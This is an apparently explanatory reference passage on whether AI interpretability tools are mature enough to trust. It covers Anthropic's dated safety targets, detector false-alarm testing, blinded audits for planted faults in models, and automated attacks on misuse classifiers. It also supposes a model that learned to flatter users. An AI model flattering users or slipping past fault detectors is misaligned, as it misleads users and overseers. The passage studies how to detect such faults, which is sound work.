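### Seventeen years on average

Boiler rules followed disasters, but most software techniques spread without any. *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) traced how long technologies such as Unix, compilers and structured programming took to spread. They usually took 15 to 20 years, with an average of 17 and a range of 11 to 23. Shaw's slides also give 15 to 20 years. Going from a working technology to wide availability took 7.5 years on average.

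*Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) describes six phases in the maturation of a software technology and the events that separate them. A technology enters the fifth phase when people outside the group that developed it start using it. It enters the sixth when there is substantial evidence of its value, and the final markers are use by 40% and then 70% of the community. Sparse autoencoders reached outside users very quickly, partly because Google DeepMind released them for free, but the evidence of their value is still mixed.

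Researchers began using probes widely in about 2016. Adding 17 years gives 2033, with a range from 2027 to 2039. If the probes that Google and Anthropic described in January 2026 count as a working technology, adding 7.5 years to that date also gives 2033. The two estimates agree partly by luck. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, points out that Redwine and Riddle defined "technology" loosely enough to include whole research areas, single products and military standards. AI agents may also make the field mature much sooner.

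Wide use does not prove that a technique works. Pfleeger notes that many companies adopted the Software Engineering Institute's five-level scale for programming teams well before anyone had studied its effects. Companies also bought programming tools that were no longer sold by the time she wrote.

### Public targets and formal standards

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the best-known target for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Anthropic later included a narrower target in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates. The table also includes an unrelated goal from the roadmap as an example of a more measurable target.

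| Target | Set | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | "By 2027" | Open |
| Interpretability becomes an "MRI for AI" | April 2025 | Within 5 to 10 years, as a bet | Open |
| Interpretability adds "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
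| Anthropic's own attacks on its misuse classifiers match those of outsiders | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

Amodei's 2027 target is hard to measure because without a list of a model's problems, nobody can say what "most" of them would be. The deadline is also unclear. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, less than four weeks remained in early December 2026.

Ecologists have a way to estimate a total they cannot count, which they use for fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search the same model independently. One finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The estimated total is

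*20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30*

Together the teams have found 25 different problems, or about 83% of the estimated total. The estimated total is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to find, and a model's most dangerous problems may well be among these. Still, the estimate would let outsiders check a claim that the teams had found "most" of the problems.

The roadmap's interpretability goal was part of a larger goal to keep Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave. It applied to the company's alignment assessments, which examine whether Claude behaves that way. Anthropic had high confidence that it could carry out the rest of these assessments as planned but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, partly because they might not be finished in time for a release. When Anthropic retired the goal, its *Previous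 goals* (2026) reported that all the company's recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include evidence from interpretability. This shows that Anthropic uses the methods, but not how much they add to behavioural testing.

For another part of the same goal, Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It could have judged interpretability the same way, by counting the problems that no other method found.

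The goal about attacks came closer to this. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human attacks on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. But Anthropic judged the result itself. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* about the company's release policy, which lets the company decide whether its own safety arguments are good enough.

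The roadmap no longer includes any interpretability goals. Anthropic (2026) says it is still considering which goals are most useful for alignment and will publish more later.

Formal standards can't yet be used to reject a bad explanation. In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explaining AI systems. Its stated purpose is guidance, and it offers a "non-exhaustive taxonomy" of methods (ISO/IEC, 2025). A taxonomy can help a developer choose a method and describe it in terms that others understand, but it doesn't give an inspector a test to apply. Amodei wrote in 2025 that it was not even clear what a law on interpretability should require companies to do.

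### Seven proposed milestones

The seven milestones in the table are this reference's own proposals, and no laboratory or standards body has adopted them. The pass marks are provisional, like Soulé's first limits for aircraft, and people should revise them as they gain experience. Each method should have to pass the milestones separately, since probes could become dependable long before circuits do.

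| Milestone | Pass mark | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories share a specification | An outside tester applies it to both laboratories' detectors, and some existing detectors fail | Google and Anthropic have published separate limits and tests |
| Published data predict results on a new model | Over 20 forecasts, the total error is at most half that of assuming no change | Some curves work within one model; carrying them to another is largely untested |
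| Blinded teams agree about the same model | Agreement of at least 0.7 after correction for chance, with 80% of predictions correct | Three teams disagreed about permutation networks, though they did not work blind |
| Internal methods find more planted faults than black-box methods at equal cost | A lead of 15 percentage points, with no more false reports | Results differ between benchmarks |
| Newcomers match experts by following a manual | 90% of the experts' typical score on an unpublished task | The best AI agent reached 77% of the experts' score in SAEScientist-Bench |
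| The field keeps a public record of failed findings | Independent retests on record for 40 of 50 randomly chosen findings | Researchers have proposed such a record |
| A design change based on internal evidence works | Three cases from at least two developers, each with its effect predicted in advance | Goodfire's fixes to training on Ai2's data come closest |

Two laboratories could easily agree on a specification loose enough for their current detectors to pass. The tester should therefore try the limits on a range of detectors before the limits are adopted, and publish how many fail. It would also help to involve other people in setting the limits. Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules* gives seats on the board to an operating engineer and to representatives of users, manufacturers and insurers. For a detector, the equivalent of the operating engineer is a reviewer who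 deals with the alarms.

The tester also needs enough data. Suppose the specification allows false alarms on 0.1% of harmless conversations. If a detector's true rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance that it raises no false alarm in 3,000 conversations is

*0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

A detector that raises no false alarms in 3,000 harmless conversations has therefore probably met the limit. The conversations should be new to both companies, and the test also needs a separate set of harmful ones to check that the detector doesn't pass simply by never raising an alarm.

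A forecast about a new model is only impressive if it beats the assumption that the new model will be like the last one. The comparison is

*skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no change)*

Suppose a probe missed 10% of attacks on the old model, researchers forecast 14% for the new one, and the measured rate is 16%. The forecast is off by 2 points and the assumption of no change by 6, so the skill is 0.67, above the pass mark of 0.5. Forecasters would not raise their skill by choosing quantities that rarely change, because the assumption of no change would do well too. They could make their results look better by publishing only the successful forecasts, so someone else should choose all 20 quantities and hold the forecasts until the measurements are complete. At least some of the models should come from a company whose data the forecasters did not use.

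Blinded teams should receive the same model and the same questions but have no contact with each other. Comparing their written explanations would be difficult, because two correct explanations can look quite different. Instead, each team could predict what will happen when a referee changes particular activations. Most changes may do nothing, which makes agreement easy. If each team answers "no effect" for a random 90% of the changes, they will agree on

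*0.9² + 0.1² = 82%*

of them by chance. A standard correction subtracts this from the observed agreement and divides by the most that skill could have added. Teams that agree 90% of the time would then score (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is well short of 0.7. Two teams that learned from the same mentor and use the same tools might also share the same mistakes. This is why the referee has to make the changes and check the predictions, and why the teams should preferably use different tools.

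The contest over planted faults needs about 100 models for each method. With that many, two equally good methods that each find about half the faults will typically differ by about 7 percentage points through luck alone, so a lead of about 15 points is the smallest that would be convincing. Some of the models should have no fault, to catch investigators who always report one. The methods have to be compared at equal cost, including staff time and the computing needed to train any autoencoders, though the training cost can fairly be spread over all the audits that use the autoencoders.

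An organiser who wanted internal methods to win could choose faults that suit those methods or run the black-box methods carelessly. The best protection is to have people who favour black-box methods run them, and to have a separate group plant the faults without knowing which tools either team will use. So far, black-box tools have done best in AuditBench, while the tool that translates activations into English has beaten its baselines on another benchmark.

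The newcomers who test a manual should know how to program but have no research experience in interpretability, and they should not be able to ask its writers for help. Newcomers could match the experts on a very easy task even without the manual, so a second group should attempt the task without it, and the first group has to do clearly better. If both groups can hand the whole task to an AI agent, the experiment mostly measures the agent's ability, so the organisers should run it with and without AI assistants.

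A public record of failures is easy to fill with trivial ones. Drawing 50 findings at random from papers published two years earlier makes this harder, because the organisers can't choose which findings people should have retested. The record should also include successful retests, so that readers can see how often a method works. Companies' failures are the hardest to include, because many never reach a paper. Boiler insurers were in a similar position, and the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907) proposed making them report their inspections to the state. AI companies might accept a similar requirement if reports could leave out the model's name and anything useful to attackers. Users of the record would also have to show that it had changed something, for instance by naming a tool they had stopped using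 because of an entry.

Of the seven, design changes are the closest to everyday engineering work. Suppose researchers find that a model flatters users because of a mechanism it learned from a group of training examples. They predict that removing those examples will halve the flattery without harming other abilities. The developer then trains one copy with the examples and one without, and measures how both behave. The measurement can't rely on the probe that suggested the change, because the new training might have changed the probe's readings without affecting the behaviour. A third copy, trained after removing the same number of examples chosen by an ordinary search of the data, would show whether looking inside the model worked better than the search.

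Training a leading model three times costs far too much, so most of these tests would have to use smaller models, and the developer would need some reason to expect the same result at full size. A company could also credit interpretability with a change it was going to make anyway. To rule this out, its engineers should record their plans before they see the internal evidence.

### Weaker signs

Funding, prizes and paper counts can be encouraging, but they are weak evidence that interpretability tools work. Funding reflects what investors and customers expect. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire is better evidence of demand than a research grant would be, but companies also paid for the programming tools that Pfleeger describes. Prizes usually go to new ideas, whereas much of the work behind these milestones is retesting old ones. Paper counts can mislead because a method can attract hundreds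 of papers before anyone runs the control that exposes its faults, as happened with saliency maps.

The number of features found is probably the most misleading milestone, because it depends on the size of autoencoder that researchers choose. Amodei cites more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet as a significant step, while estimating that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Many of those features never switch on, and an engineer can't tell from the total whether the autoencoder has a feature for the fault she is looking for. Similarly, inspectors for the Brockton boiler's insurer found thousands of visible cracks every year, but that count didn't show whether they could find hidden ones.
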